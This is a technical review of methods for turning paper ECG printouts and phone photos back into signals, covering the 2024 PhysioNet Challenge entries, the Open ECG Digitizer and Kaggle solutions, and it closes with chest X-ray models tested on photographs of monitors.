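The first stage straightens the page with the Hough transform, a method for finding straight lines. The equation r = x·cos θ + y·sin θ describes any straight line in an image, where r is the line's distance from the corner and θ sets its direction. For each pixel on an edge, the program adds one to the count of every pair (r, θ) whose line passes through that pixel. The pixels of a printed grid line all add to the same pair, giving it a high count. The program keeps only lines within a certain range of angles, checks that enough of them are parallel,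 and rotates the image to make them level. This worked on more than 99.7% of the images. The failures the team inspected had extreme colours or distortions that made the lines hard to find.

The second stage finds the trace. It uses nnU-Net, a program from the German Cancer Research Center that builds and trains a network to suit a given set of medical images. The network is a U-Net, which shrinks an image in steps to capture its overall layout and then enlarges it again to label each pixel. Here it labels each pixel with the lead it belongs to, if any, producing a mask for each lead that maps the pixels in its trace. ECG-Image-Kit records which pixels it draws for each lead, so the team had correct masks for all its training images without marking any by hand.

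The third stage turns each mask into voltages. In every column of pixels, the program takes the average height of the lead's pixels and converts it:

v(x) = (h(x) − h₀) / s

where h(x) is the average height in column x, h₀ is the height of zero volts, and s is the number of pixels per millivolt. At ECG-Image-Kit's default resolution of 200 dots per inch, a millivolt is 79 pixels tall and a second is 197 pixels wide. The lead's position on the page tells the program when the signal starts.

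Krones and colleagues found that this last stage sometimes missed the peaks, probably in part because of averaging. If a spike is so narrow that its rise and fall share one column, the average is about half the true height. Flattened spikes lower the SNR considerably, even on a perfect scan.

### What the team assumed about every page

The team assumed that every page had the same leads in the same order and position, one full-length lead, and a constant resolution and grid scale. The hidden pages fit these assumptions because Reyna and colleagues drew them with ECG-Image-Kit's default layout and resolution. In *ECG Digitiser*, the system's public code, Krones advises users to supply images with this layout and resolution.

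Nobody has published a test that breaks these assumptions one at a time, so their effects on a phone photo have to be inferred.

Position is probably the most fragile of them. Krones and colleagues suspect that their network relied on each lead being in its usual place and didn't read the printed lead names. If a photo includes some of the desk and the page fills only the middle 80% of the frame's width, traces near the left and right edges move inward by up to a tenth of the frame's width. That is nearly half the length a 2.5-second lead would normally have in the image. A network that relies on position would cut leads in the wrong places and assign part of one to its neighbour. On the standard page, lead I sits beside lead aVR, which usually points the other way. If a signal is exactly inverted, the error is twice as tall as the signal and the score is −6 dB. The team tried to reduce the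 program's dependence on position by detecting a box around each lead and reading the text, but could not get reliable results.

The assumption that each page has one full-length lead can't explain the photo scores, because the hidden pages each had one strip and photographing a page doesn't change that. The assumption would matter at a hospital whose machines print three strips.

The first stage also treats the page as if a single rotation could level it. Stenhede, Bjørnstad and Ranjbar (2026), in *Digitizing paper ECGs at scale*, say that rotation is typically enough for a scan, but a photo also needs its perspective corrected. When the camera is tilted, parallel grid lines converge and no rotation can make them all level. If one row still slopes by 1 degree, a 2.5-second lead drifts by 1.1 millimetres, or 0.11 millivolts. The official scoring penalises this slope, though not a constant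 vertical offset. For a signal with a root-mean-square voltage of 0.25 millivolts, the drift alone would limit the score to about 18 dB, and to about 6 dB on the ten-second strip, which is four times as long. Stenhede and colleagues saw a slight drift in their own program's output for some low-scoring scans, and suggest that small errors in measuring the page's rotation caused it.

A curled page bends the grid lines, so fewer pixels fall along any one straight line and the Hough transform has more trouble detecting the grid. The curl also compresses the trace wherever the paper slopes away from the camera. A 20-degree slope shrinks the horizontal scale by 6%.

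### What a wrong scale costs

A phone photo's scale changes with the camera's distance. For the monitor photos, that distance ranged from 10 to 15 inches, so the same ECG could appear a third smaller in one photo than in another.

Suppose the grid in a photo is 20% smaller than the program assumes. A one-millivolt peak that should be 79 pixels tall is only 63, and the program reports 0.8 millivolts. Every value comes out at 0.8 of the true one, so the error at each instant is 0.2 of the signal:

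SNR = 10 · log₁₀( Σ yᵢ² / Σ (0.2yᵢ)² ) = 10 · log₁₀(25) ≈ 14 dB

Even if the program did everything else perfectly, it could score at most 14 dB on this photo, though a score of 14 dB would still have won the competition.

The photo squeezes the time axis as well. Krones and colleagues don't explain how they convert columns to seconds, but if they use a constant here too, a 2.5-second lead comes out two seconds long. When a simplified lead with three triangular spikes, each 0.1 seconds wide and spaced 0.8 seconds apart on a flat line, is squeezed this way, the scoring's sideways alignment matches up the middle spike but leaves the outer two out of place.

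| Scale error | Score if only the heights are wrong | Displacement of the outer spikes | Score if only the timing is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 dB | 0.016 s | 7.6 dB |
| 5% | 26 dB | 0.04 s | 1.1 dB |
| 10% | 20 dB | 0.08 s | −1.2 dB |
| 20% | 14 dB | 0.16 s | −1.2 dB |

A 5% error in height is harmless, but a 5% error in timing produces almost as much error as signal. With a 10% timing error, the outer spikes hardly overlap the true ones, so the score can't fall much further. If heights and timing are both 20% off, the score rises slightly, to −0.4 dB, because the misplaced spikes are lower and add less error.

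A program could correct this uniform squeeze by stretching every lead to fill its 2.5 seconds, but it would still misplace spikes when tilt or curl squeezes one end of a lead more than the other. Stenhede and colleagues examined their lower-scoring reconstructions and concluded that misalignment was probably the main cause of the low scores, because the heartbeat shapes were not obviously wrong.

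The timing scores in the table are close to SignalSavants' scores on photos, so geometry alone could explain the photo results. Mislabelled leads or a trace that the network failed to find could also explain them.

### Three models that two tests ranked differently

Krones and colleagues compared three versions of the system, M1, M2 and M3. The official scores below are for scans of clean paper.

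| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 20,000 | 45,000 | 69,000, then 100 more for fine-tuning |
| Distortions | Headers, calibration marks, wrinkles, rotation, cropping | M1's, plus handwriting, QR codes and various colours | Same as M2 |
| Masks | Sparse | Dense | Dense |
| Cross-validation | 17.02 dB | 12.58 dB | 15.27 dB |
| Official score | 12.15 dB | 9.42 dB | 4.20 dB |
| Difference | −4.87 dB | −3.16 dB | −11.07 dB |

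The sparse masks contain only the pixels that ECG-Image-Kit reports, and the dense masks also fill in the gaps between those pixels. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a small set of new images.

M1 ranked first in both tests. M3 scored 2.7 dB higher than M2 in cross-validation but 5.2 dB lower on the hidden scans, so a developer choosing between them by cross-validation would have picked the one that did much worse on real scans. M1's first place in both tests is weak evidence that cross-validation is reliable, since a random guess would pick the best of the three one time in three.

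The fine-tuning is an obvious possible cause of M3's poor result. M2 and M3 used the same distortions and the same kind of mask, and 24,000 extra drawings seem unlikely to have done so much damage by themselves. A model can lose some of what it has learned when it trains further on a few images. According to the paper, the team trained M3 locally, then fine-tuned it on 100 images from the "hidden Challenge train data". That phrase is ambiguous, but the Challenge rules say that the organisers ran each team's training code on a small subset of the training set to check for errors, and the fine-tuning may have happened then. If the team had already done its cross-validation, the 15.27 dB would be M3's score before fine-tuning and the 4.20 dB its score afterwards. Scoring M3 on the hidden scans without the fine-tuning would have shown whether the fine-tuning was to blame.

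M1 and M2 differ in the number of images, the distortions and the masks, so the 2.7 dB gap between them on the hidden scans could come from any of the three. Their cross-validation scores may not be comparable. If the team tested each model on drawings with the same distortions it had trained on, M2's test images were harder than M1's, and some of the 4.4 dB gap between their scores comes from that difference in difficulty.

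No two of these models differ in only one respect, so comparing them can't isolate the cause of a difference in scores. Starting from M1 and changing the number of images, the distortions, the masks and the fine-tuning one at a time would take five models. Even then, training the same model twice can give different scores, and the paper reports only one result for each model.

Krones and colleagues regard M2 and M3 as more advanced in principle, but say they overfitted more easily and would have needed more images to match M1. Overfitting usually means a model has learned the peculiarities of its training images and does badly on others. M3 did well on drawings it had not trained on, so it can't have overfitted in that sense, at least before fine-tuning. It may have learned features that all the drawings shared and the scans lacked, a problem that cross-validation on drawings can't reveal.

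Adding distortions did not obviously help either. The hidden pages had QR codes in the corner, as did some of the drawings used for M2 and M3, but M1 still scored highest after training without QR codes.

### The photo scores probably belong to M3

PhysioNet published these scores for SignalSavants. The last column converts each score to error power as a share of signal power.

| Images | Score | Error power |
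|---|---|---|
| Drawings, the team's own cross-validation | 17.02 dB | 2% |
| Scans of clean paper, leaderboard | 12.15 dB | 6% |
| Colour scans of clean paper | 4.93 dB | 32% |
| Greyscale scans of clean paper | 3.48 dB | 45% |
| Colour scans of deteriorated paper | 0.51 dB | 89% |
| Black-and-white scans of deteriorated paper | 0.51 dB | 89% |
| Phone photos of stained paper | −0.72 dB | 118% |
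| Phone photos of clean paper | −1.07 dB | 128% |
| Phone photos of deteriorated paper | −1.30 dB | 135% |
| Monitor photos | −1.76 dB | 150% |

The first score is the team's own figure and the other nine are official. The first two scores belong to M1, and the other eight come from the later run, for which each team picked one entry, so the table doesn't show one model getting steadily worse. SignalSavants very likely picked M3. The average of the team's two clean-scan scores in that run is 4.20 dB, exactly the official score the paper gives for M3. The example command in Krones's public code also loads M3. The paper doesn't explain the choice, but the team may have hoped that the model with the most varied training would do best on unfamiliar images.

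The fall from 12.15 dB to 4.93 dB mostly reflects the switch from M1 to M3, not any change in the images, since both scores are for scans of clean paper. If M3 was the chosen entry, nobody has published M1's score on a phone photo. The model that won the competition might have done better on photos than M3 or just as badly.

The scores of 17.02 dB on drawings and 12.15 dB on scans can be fairly compared, because both are for M1 and the hidden ECGs also come from PTB-XL. But the comparison is inexact, because the paper doesn't say whether the team's own scoring aligned the signals as the official scoring did. If the team's scoring didn't align them, the real gap is larger than 4.87 dB. PhysioNet's checklist for conference papers allowed teams to report cross-validation results only if they noted that these weren't comparable to the official scores.

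The comparisons within the later run are more informative about cameras. Colour scans and phone photos of clean paper show the same printed sheets, and the same model processed both, so the 6.0 dB gap between their scores comes from how the organisers captured the page. Scores on scans of clean and deteriorated paper differ by 4.4 dB. The organisers used the same scanner for both, and the main differences are the damage to the paper and the creases the scanner made in the brittle sheets.

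The monitor photos scored lowest, although they had no stains, creases or printer blur. The screen showed the organisers' original drawings, which came from the same software as the training images, and photographing them was enough to bring the score down to −1.76 dB. Besides moiré and the varying distance, the screen's resolution may have reduced the detail. A letter-sized page drawn at 200 dots per inch is 1,700 pixels tall, but the monitor had only 1,050 rows of pixels. If the organisers displayed the whole page at once, the image lost more than a third of its rows before it was photographed.

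M3 scored 15.27 dB in cross-validation on drawings, 4.20 dB on clean scans and −1.07 dB on phone photos of clean paper. Its cross-validation score therefore overstated its performance on phone photos by 16 dB. Most of the decibel loss occurred between drawings and scans, but error power increased more between scans and photos, rising from 3% on drawings to 38% on scans and 128% on photos.

The small differences among the photo scores mean little. A flat line would have scored higher than the program on all four kinds of photo, so the program's scores of −0.72 dB on stained paper and −1.07 dB on clean paper are not evidence that it recovered more of the signal from the stained paper.

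### Why the runner-up did better across all conditions

BAPORLab, the runner-up, averaged 1.47 dB over all eight conditions, compared with 0.57 dB for SignalSavants. BAPORLab scored higher in six conditions, and SignalSavants scored slightly higher in the other two, phone photos of stained paper and black-and-white scans of deteriorated paper.

In the later run, BAPORLab led SignalSavants on clean scans as well as on photos, by about 1.3 dB on each kind of scan. On the leaderboard, which ranked the teams on the same kinds of scan, SignalSavants had led by 6.7 dB. The change of model from M1 to M3 was therefore enough to reverse the order on scans alone. BAPORLab's clean-scan score hardly changed between the two runs.

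Photos widened the lead. Two conditions, phone photos of deteriorated paper and monitor photos, account for more than half of the 0.9 dB gap between the two averages. BAPORLab scored 0.81 dB and 0.12 dB on them, which still indicates very poor reconstructions. *Segmentation-based Extraction of Key Components from ECG Images* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes BAPORLab's method, which also relies on a segmentation network, so segmentation alone can't explain the difference.

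### The team's explanation and its limits

Krones and colleagues attribute the gap between their own scores and those on the hidden data to training images that did not match real conditions closely enough. They say the fixed assumptions also lowered scores. They also say the approach "can be easily adjusted" as long as the training data "mimic the deployment settings", and that it is easier to apply to new sources than older methods that depend on details such as a particular grid colour.

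This is plausible for the segmentation network, which should find the trace more often in photos with shadows, moiré and pages in different positions if it has trained on similar ones. The other two stages don't learn from training images, so more phone photos wouldn't enable them to correct perspective or measure the grid. Someone would have to add those steps or replace the constants with measurements from each picture. If the program read a tilted page at a fixed scale, it would misplace the spikes even with a perfect mask.

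Retraining the network on photos also takes more work than retraining it on drawings. ECG-Image-Kit supplies each drawing with a mask showing which pixels belong to which lead, but photos don't come with one. A developer would have to mark the pixels by hand, or work out how the camera distorted the page and warp the original mask to match. The organisers' photos come with the true voltages, which are enough to score a program but don't directly provide the masks the network needs for training.

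The scores on damaged paper also cast doubt on the Oxford Internet Institute's description of the system as ready for decades of old records. On scans of deteriorated pages, which involve no camera, the later entry's error was nearly as large as the signal. M1 might do better on such pages, but a hospital could not tell from its 17.02 dB in cross-validation or its 12.15 dB on clean scans.

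## Later ECG systems, with simulated training images and with real photos

SignalSavants, who won the 2024 Challenge, blamed their low photo scores on unrealistic training images and on fixed assumptions about the page. A team at a Norwegian hospital later replaced most of these assumptions with measurements but still trained its program only on simulated images. The Challenge's organisers then released thousands of real photos and scans, which more than 1,400 teams used in a competition to build digitizers.

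### Measuring the page instead of assuming it

The Open ECG Digitizer comes from Akershus University Hospital, which had also entered the 2024 Challenge as Ahus AI Lab. Stenhede and colleagues described it in a preprint in October 2025 and in a journal version, with the same scores, in January 2026. They trained it on simulated images, which they made from a Brazilian ECG collection with a modified version of ECG-Image-Kit. They varied the colour and width of the trace, added text, tilted the pages and pasted them onto photographic backgrounds. They used no photo or scan of an actual printout during development.

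The first of the program's five modules is a U-Net that labels every pixel as trace, grid line, text or background. SignalSavants' network assigned each pixel to a lead, probably by its position on the page. The Norwegian program assigns leads in a later module, so a page that fills only part of the frame should cause less trouble.

The second module corrects perspective. Like SignalSavants' program, it uses the Hough transform, which represents each line in the image by an angle θ and a distance r. When someone photographs a page at a slant, its parallel grid lines converge towards a vanishing point (a, b), and every line through that point satisfies

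r = a·cos θ + b·sin θ

This curve is almost straight over the narrow range of angles that the grid lines cover, so a whole family of grid lines appears as a row of points along one straight line in the plot of r against θ. The program searches for the row along which the counts vary most, since evenly spaced grid lines produce high counts with low ones between them. It then records the angle at each end of the row. If the two angles are equal, the grid lines are parallel and the page only needs rotating. Otherwise, the difference between the angles shows how strongly the lines converge. The program finds one such row for the horizontal lines and one for the vertical lines, then redraws the image so that both families are straight and at right angles to each other, whereas SignalSavants' program could only rotate the page.

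The third module identifies the layout. A second, smaller network finds the printed lead names, and the program compares their positions with a list of known layouts. Each missing name adds a fixed penalty, so the program can still choose the right layout when a stain hides a few names.

The fourth module measures the grid. It adds up the grid-line probabilities in each column of pixels to get a sequence x[n], then computes the autocorrelation

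R[m] = Σ x[n] · x[n + m]

which is large when a shift of *m* pixels puts grid lines on top of other grid lines. The program compares R with a template that has thin lines every *d* pixels and heavy lines every 5*d*, and searches for the *d* that fits best. It does the same for the rows. If a millimetre covers 6.3 pixels in a photo, the program uses 63 pixels per millivolt, where SignalSavants' program would have used 79. The grid only gives distances in millimetres, though. Converting them to seconds also requires the paper speed, usually 25 or 50 millimetres per second, and a wrong choice would double or halve every interval.

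The last module turns the labelled pixels into voltages. Where two leads touch, it cuts between them along a path that crosses as little of the trace as possible, then joins the pieces that most plausibly belong together. It leaves gaps where it can't recover the signal.

These modules remove several of SignalSavants' assumptions, but the geometry still depends on the page being flat. Perspective correction straightens a flat sheet seen at an angle, and the program uses a single grid spacing for each axis. On a curled sheet the spacing varies, so a single value will be wrong for part of the page.

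### Higher scores, but a similar drop from scan to phone

Two of the Challenge's organisers ran the finished program on the hidden images. For each capture condition, the table compares the program with the entry that SignalSavants submitted.

| Capture condition | Open ECG Digitizer | Error power as a share of signal power | Gain over SignalSavants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour scan, clean paper | 7.34 dB | 18% | 2.4 dB |
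| Greyscale scan, clean paper | 7.24 dB | 19% | 3.8 dB |
| Phone photo, clean paper | 1.05 dB | 79% | 2.1 dB |
| Phone photo, stained paper | 2.03 dB | 63% | 2.8 dB |
| Phone photo, deteriorated paper | 1.59 dB | 69% | 2.9 dB |
| Colour scan, deteriorated paper | 1.82 dB | 66% | 1.3 dB |
| Black-and-white scan, deteriorated paper | 1.73 dB | 67% | 1.2 dB |
| Monitor photo | 2.11 dB | 62% | 3.9 dB |

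Stenhede and colleagues describe their algorithm as the first to score above zero in every condition. Its scores improved most on monitor photos, which makes sense because it measures the scale, and the distance between phone and screen varied so much. The algorithm does better than SignalSavants on both colour scans and phone photos of clean paper, but its score drops by about as much from the scans to the photos, 6.3 dB compared with 6.0 dB.

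The scans of deteriorated paper suggest why, because they scored almost as low as the photos even though no camera was involved and perspective can't have lowered their scores. Stenhede and colleagues suspect that curvature in the paper misaligned the recovered signals with the true ones. Their program can't correct this.

They also say that the Open ECG Digitizer improves on earlier work for every type of image. This is true of the scores by condition, but SignalSavants' best model, M1, did better on clean scans. It scored 12.15 dB on them during the contest, while the Open ECG Digitizer averages 7.29 dB on the same kinds of scan. M1 assumed a scale and layout that happened to be right for those pages, whereas a measured scale can be slightly wrong. In the simplified lead described earlier, a 2% error in the time scale was enough to limit the score to 7.6 dB.

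### The same printouts on a scanner and two phones

The team also tested the program on paper from its own hospital. Between February and April 2025, cardiology staff kept printouts that they would normally have thrown away when a patient went home. The pages had been through ordinary handling, and some had bends or handwritten notes, according to a 2026 paper by Reyna and colleagues on their image database. The team scanned each page and photographed it with two phones held at a slight angle. The hospital prints an ECG on two pages with six leads each, so 266 ECGs, one per patient, produced 1,596 images. The true signals came from the hospital's archive.

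| Device | Mean SNR | Standard deviation | Error power as a share of signal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office scanner | 19.65 dB | 5.20 dB | 1% |
| OnePlus Nord CE 2 | 12.19 dB | 4.65 dB | 6% |
| iPhone 16 Pro Max | 10.47 dB | 3.94 dB | 9% |

This measures the shift gap more cleanly than the Challenge does, because the patients, the sheets and the program were the same each time. The differences of 7.5 and 9.2 dB therefore come from how the team captured the pages. A hospital that tested the program only on scans would have expected an error of about 1% of signal power, but would have got six to nine times as much with the phones.

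The iPhone scored 1.7 dB lower than the OnePlus even though its pictures had more pixels (about 24 million versus 16 million), so resolution can't have been the main problem. Scores also varied a lot from one ECG to another. If the iPhone scores follow a bell curve, about one in six was below 6.5 dB, where the error exceeds 22% of the signal power.

The choice of printouts affected the scores even more than the choice of device. The program scored higher on phone photos from the hospital than on clean scans from the Challenge. It averaged 19.65 dB on the hospital's scans, which would have been a poor predictor of the 7.34 dB it scored on scans of the Challenge's pages.

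### Why a quarter of a millimetre matters

Stenhede and colleagues think that paper speed explains much of the difference between the two collections. The hospital prints at 50 millimetres per second, while the Challenge's pages represent 25. At the slower speed, a heartbeat takes up half the width, so the printout preserves less detail. (Stenhede and colleagues call 25 the "higher" speed, which must be a slip.)

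A small calculation shows how large this effect could be. If a program draws a signal y(t) late by a short time δ, the error is roughly δ times the signal's slope. Error power therefore grows with δ², so halving δ adds 20 · log₁₀(2), or about 6 dB, to the score. Suppose creases and blur move half the spikes a quarter of a millimetre to the left and the other half the same distance to the right, so that shifting the whole lead can't help. At 25 millimetres per second, that distance is 0.01 seconds, and for triangular spikes 0.1 seconds wide the score is about 10 dB. At 50 millimetres per second, it is 0.005 seconds and the score is about 15 dB.

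The two sets of clean scans differ by 12.3 dB, so on this estimate paper speed could explain about half of the gap. It would explain less if the program mismeasured the grid spacing, because a 2% error in scale stays 2% on faster paper. Two other differences could account for the rest: the hospital's ECG machines filtered out frequencies above about 42 hertz, which left less fine detail to recover, and the organisers drew the Challenge pages at only 200 dots per inch before printing them. Printing the same ECGs at both speeds would measure the effect of speed alone.

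The calculation fits the misalignment the team saw in its low-scoring reconstructions and supports their doubts about SNR. A doctor would hardly notice a spike a quarter of a millimetre out of place, but that error can keep the score near 10 dB. The team could shift each lead by up to 0.1 seconds during scoring, but the average shift was 2 milliseconds or less on all three devices. The misplacement must therefore vary along the lead, which a single shift can't correct.

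The team believes the phone reconstructions are still good enough to use. That may be right for judging rhythm, but they didn't test whether doctors or diagnostic software reach the same conclusions from the recovered signals as from the originals, and they say such a study is still needed.

### A second competition, with real photos to train on

On 21 October 2025, PhysioNet (2025) called recovering ECG signals from images "a largely unsolved problem" and opened a new contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. The contest offered $50,000 in prizes and gave competitors three months. This time the training data included images of physical printouts. Albumentations' *PhysioNet*, a page of the winning teams' solutions, lists 1,689 competitors in 1,424 teams.

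For training, teams received the 977 PTB-XL recordings from the hidden test set used for the published 2024 scores. Each recording came with nine images, the original drawing and eight that covered the capture conditions in which the 2024 entries had done poorly.

Reyna and colleagues report that the organisers scored the Kaggle entries on hidden validation and test subsets of the same database, but the paper doesn't break these subsets down by hospital or capture condition. Since the 977 PTB-XL recordings were public, the hidden images probably came mainly from the 1,000 Emory ECGs. In that case, the entries were tested on new patients but with familiar equipment, because the organisers had used the same scanner, monitor and monitor-photo phone for both collections. They had also photographed the Emory printouts with a phone model used for the mouldy PTB-XL pages. A high score on such images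 would show that a program can read new ECGs captured in familiar ways.

The scoring rule had also changed. According to *End-to-End ECG Digitisation with Soft Segmentation and BiLSTM Signal Reconstruction*, by McIntosh, Lashgari and colleagues, the competition shifts the recovered signal by up to 0.2 seconds to find the best match, removes any constant offset from each lead, and then compares total signal power with total error power across all twelve leads. In 2024 the permitted shift was half a second.

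How scores are averaged over images can make a larger difference. Qasmi and Ali average the power ratios before converting to decibels, and they suggest that the leading teams designed their programs around this rule. Two ECGs that score 20 dB and 0 dB have power ratios of 100 and 1, which average 50.5, so their combined score is 17 dB, whereas averaging the decibel scores directly would give 10 dB. A score near 20 dB under this rule is less impressive than the same score in the 2024 tables, though the rule can't account for most of the improvement.

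Reyna and colleagues report that the best Kaggle methods exceeded 22 dB, an error below 1% of signal power. The 24th-place entry, documented in *Paper to Pulse*, scored 20.05 dB on the public leaderboard, which competitors could see during the contest, and 19.74 dB on the private one, which decided the ranking. The 0.3 dB difference indicates that the team had not tuned its program much to the public images, but it doesn't show how well the program would handle photos from phones that appear in neither set.

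These scores also weaken the argument that slow paper speed limits digitizers. The Kaggle pages are drawn at 25 millimetres per second by the same program that drew the 2024 pages. If digitizers can recover the signal from them at 20 dB or more, the printouts must still contain most of it.

### How the Kaggle programs flatten a page

Qasmi and Ali describe the method behind the strongest entries. McIntosh and colleagues and the *Paper to Pulse* team use similar first steps, adapted from code that other competitors had shared. One network finds nine landmarks on the page, which are enough to turn it upright and undo most of the tilt. A second network looks for the about 2,500 points where grid lines cross, and the program moves each point to its proper place on a flat page of 1,700 by 2,200 pixels. Correcting each small patch separately can flatten curls and creases that the Open ECG Digitizer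 leaves in the picture. A third network then reads the trace.

The flat page is the size of a letter-sized sheet at ECG-Image-Kit's default resolution. The Kaggle programs could therefore keep SignalSavants' fixed scale, but they first reshaped each photo so that the scale was correct.

Flattening also made real photos much easier to use as training data. Once the page is flat, a program can calculate where the known signal should appear and draw the training mask itself, as McIntosh and colleagues did.

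The *Paper to Pulse* program and the one by McIntosh and colleagues depend on one kind of page. *Paper to Pulse* divides each of the top three rows into four leads and treats the fourth row as a long strip of lead II. McIntosh and colleagues also cut rows into four equal parts. On a Norwegian page with six leads, these programs would divide the signals in the wrong places. The Open ECG Digitizer scores much lower on the standard page but can identify other layouts.

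### Scores from images that share a capture session

McIntosh and colleagues trained on 70% of the 977 public ECGs and tested on 147 others. They kept all nine images of each ECG in the same group, which prevented their reading networks from training on the ECGs used for testing. They scored 16.89 dB on average, with a standard deviation of 3.11 dB and similar results across image types. But the test photos came from the same phones, rooms and monitor as the training photos, often from the same session, so the system remains untested on unfamiliar equipment. According to the organisers, eight of the nine images are real photos or scans, but the team mistakenly describes all nine as synthetic and concludes that real photos are still untested.

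Qasmi and Ali got the highest scores with a program that combined parts of leading entries. They built it in steps and scored each version on the same images. They report separate results for the final version on five of the nine image types.

| Image | Rule-based tracer | Tracer on a flattened page | Trained reader on a flattened page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original drawing | −1.95 dB | −3.61 dB | 25.70 dB |
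| Phone photo, clean paper | −6.25 dB | −2.84 dB | 25.66 dB |
| Phone photo, stained paper | −5.84 dB | −2.70 dB | 25.50 dB |
| Phone photo, deteriorated paper | −5.12 dB | −2.20 dB | 25.67 dB |
| Monitor photo | −7.17 dB | −5.75 dB | 25.24 dB |
| All nine types | −4.83 dB | −3.37 dB | 25.56 dB |

The final version's scores differ by only 0.46 dB between the best and worst of the five types. Qasmi and Ali expect the other four to fall in the same range, and conclude that clinics could use such a program without first sorting images by quality.

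The experiment doesn't support that advice. All the images come from the public collection, so the program had the same advantage of familiar equipment as McIntosh and colleagues' program. Its advantage may have been larger, because its ready-made components came from entries developed on the same 977 recordings and could have been trained on the images that Qasmi and Ali used for testing. The scores therefore don't show how the program would handle photos from another clinic's phone. The rule for averaging also hides individual failures, as Qasmi and Ali point out. The scores do show that glare, stains and moiré had not destroyed the signal in most of these photos, because no program could reach 25 dB on pictures that no longer contained it.

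Qasmi and Ali also conclude that the trained reader matters more than flattening, because flattening alone raised the overall score by only 1.5 dB. But their rule-based tracer scores below zero even on the original drawing, which has no distortion to correct, so it is a poor way to measure how much flattening helps. To measure that, they would have to train the reader on pages that had not been flattened and then test it on such pages.

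Their account of the 2024 winner, SignalSavants, is unreliable. They say the program flattened the page and used a network to read voltages directly from it, but the program did neither. They were probably describing one of the Kaggle entries.

*Paper to Pulse* describes more carefully what its tests cover. The program scored 21.39 dB on 200 ECGs from a separate database, drawn with ECG-Image-Kit. In the documentation, the team describes this as a test on new signals that doesn't show how the program would do with other scanners, paper or cameras. On 20 of these ECGs, the score fell from 23.19 dB on clean drawings to 20.35 dB on severely distorted ones. The team also withdrew an earlier figure of 23.08 dB because no surviving record linked it to any held-out images.

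The same test compared measurements that doctors use. On average, the heart rate was off by 0.17 beats per minute and the QT interval by 10 milliseconds. Reyna and colleagues report that heart rates and intervals from the top Kaggle methods were statistically similar to those from the original signals. These comparisons address the weakness of SNR more directly than a higher SNR would. However, similar results across many ECGs don't rule out large errors in a few.

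### Training data or design

The published scores for phone photos of clean paper fill three of the four combinations of design and training data.

| | Trained on drawings only | Trained on real photos and scans |
|---|---|---|
| One rotation and a fixed scale | −1.07 dB (SignalSavants) | No score |
| Geometry corrected from the grid | 1.05 dB (Open ECG Digitizer) | 25.66 dB (Qasmi and Ali) |

Better geometry and more varied drawings together added about 2 dB without real photos. The next 25 dB came only after developers had real photos, so missing training data was probably the larger cause of the earlier drop. But the photos alone can't be credited with the whole gain, because Qasmi and Ali's program also flattened the page in much finer detail, used a different reader, was scored with a more generous average, and was tested on images from capture sessions already represented in its training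 data. Stenhede and colleagues found that varied training images mattered more than the choice of segmentation network, but they published no figures for this.

To separate the effect of the training data from that of the program's design, one team would have to test all four combinations itself. It would build one program with SignalSavants' fixed geometry and another that flattens the page, then train each twice, once on simulated images alone and once on the same number of images with real photos among them. All four versions would use the same network, ECGs and scoring rule. Comparing versions that differ only in data or only in design would show the effect of each. The photos may help much more when the program can flatten a page, in which case the size of each effect would depend on the other factor.

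The test photos would have to come from phones and rooms not used in training. The nine Kaggle image types allow a simple first test, because a team could leave every monitor photo out of training and then test on monitor photos. A score that stayed near 20 dB would mean that the program could handle a type of image it was not trained on, while a fall to about 2 dB, the Open ECG Digitizer's score, would mean that the high scores depended on training with photos from that particular screen and phone. The Norwegian printouts would be a harder test because the paper, phones and hospital are all different, but the Kaggle programs would first have to be adapted to handle six leads on a page.

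## Chest X-rays photographed from a monitor

Models that look for disease in chest X-rays lose much less performance on phone photos than ECG digitizers do, but the size of the loss varies between studies. Two teams that published in 2021 had people photograph X-rays displayed on computer monitors, then gave the photos to models trained on the original digital files. Average AUROC fell by 0.016 in one study and by about 0.09 in the other.

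### Eight competition models and five seconds per photo

Rajpurkar and colleagues tested eight entries from CheXpert, a competition whose organisers run submitted code on hidden images. According to *CheXphotogenic* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, they went down the leaderboard of 94 models and took the first eight they could still run. Each was an ensemble of 8 to 32 neural networks.

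The team displayed 668 X-rays from 500 patients full-screen on an ordinary office monitor, with a black background. A physician photographed them with a phone, holding it steady and centring the lungs. The physician had five seconds for each image, to imitate a busy clinic. The angle varied slightly, and some photos had moiré or faint glare. The team did not retrain or adjust the models.

Besides AUROC, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well a model's yes-or-no answers match the true ones:

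MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true alarms, false alarms and missed cases, as in the F-measure, and TN is the number of healthy cases the model labels as healthy. A perfect model scores 1, guessing scores about 0, and a model that is always wrong scores −1. Suppose 100 of 500 X-rays show a disease. A model that finds 79 of them and raises 61 false alarms has an MCC of 0.57. If it finds 76 and raises 64 false alarms, its MCC is 0.53. The eight models' average MCC fell by about this much, from 0.570 to 0.534.

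| Finding | AUROC, originals | AUROC, photos | MCC, originals | MCC, photos | Radiologists' MCC, originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 0.960 | 0.950 | 0.621 | 0.571 | 0.671 |
| Oedema (excess fluid in the lungs) | 0.926 | 0.917 | 0.550 | 0.556 | 0.507 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.885 | 0.882 | 0.587 | 0.574 | 0.548 |
| Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 0.918 | 0.914 | 0.336 | 0.316 | 0.359 |
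| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.934 | 0.921 | 0.643 | 0.580 | 0.566 |
| Published average | 0.871 | 0.856 | 0.570 | 0.534 | 0.568 |

Each published average AUROC is lower than all five findings' AUROCs above it, so it can't be their simple mean. The team may have pooled all the findings into one ranking. A simple mean falls from 0.925 to 0.917, about half the published drop. *CheXpedition* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2020), the group's first test, reported a similar drop, with ten competition models averaging 0.924 on originals and 0.916 on photos.

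All eight models did significantly worse on photos than on the originals, but only three did significantly worse than radiologists. The radiologists read the original images while the models read the photos, which gave the radiologists an advantage, so the comparison can't show how well they would read the same photos. For the other five models, any difference from the radiologists was too small for the test to detect, which doesn't establish that they were as good. On pleural effusion, seven of the eight models did significantly worse than the radiologists. Phone photography caused only half of that gap, since the models already trailed the radiologists by 0.05 on the originals.

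### A larger drop with more phones and photographers

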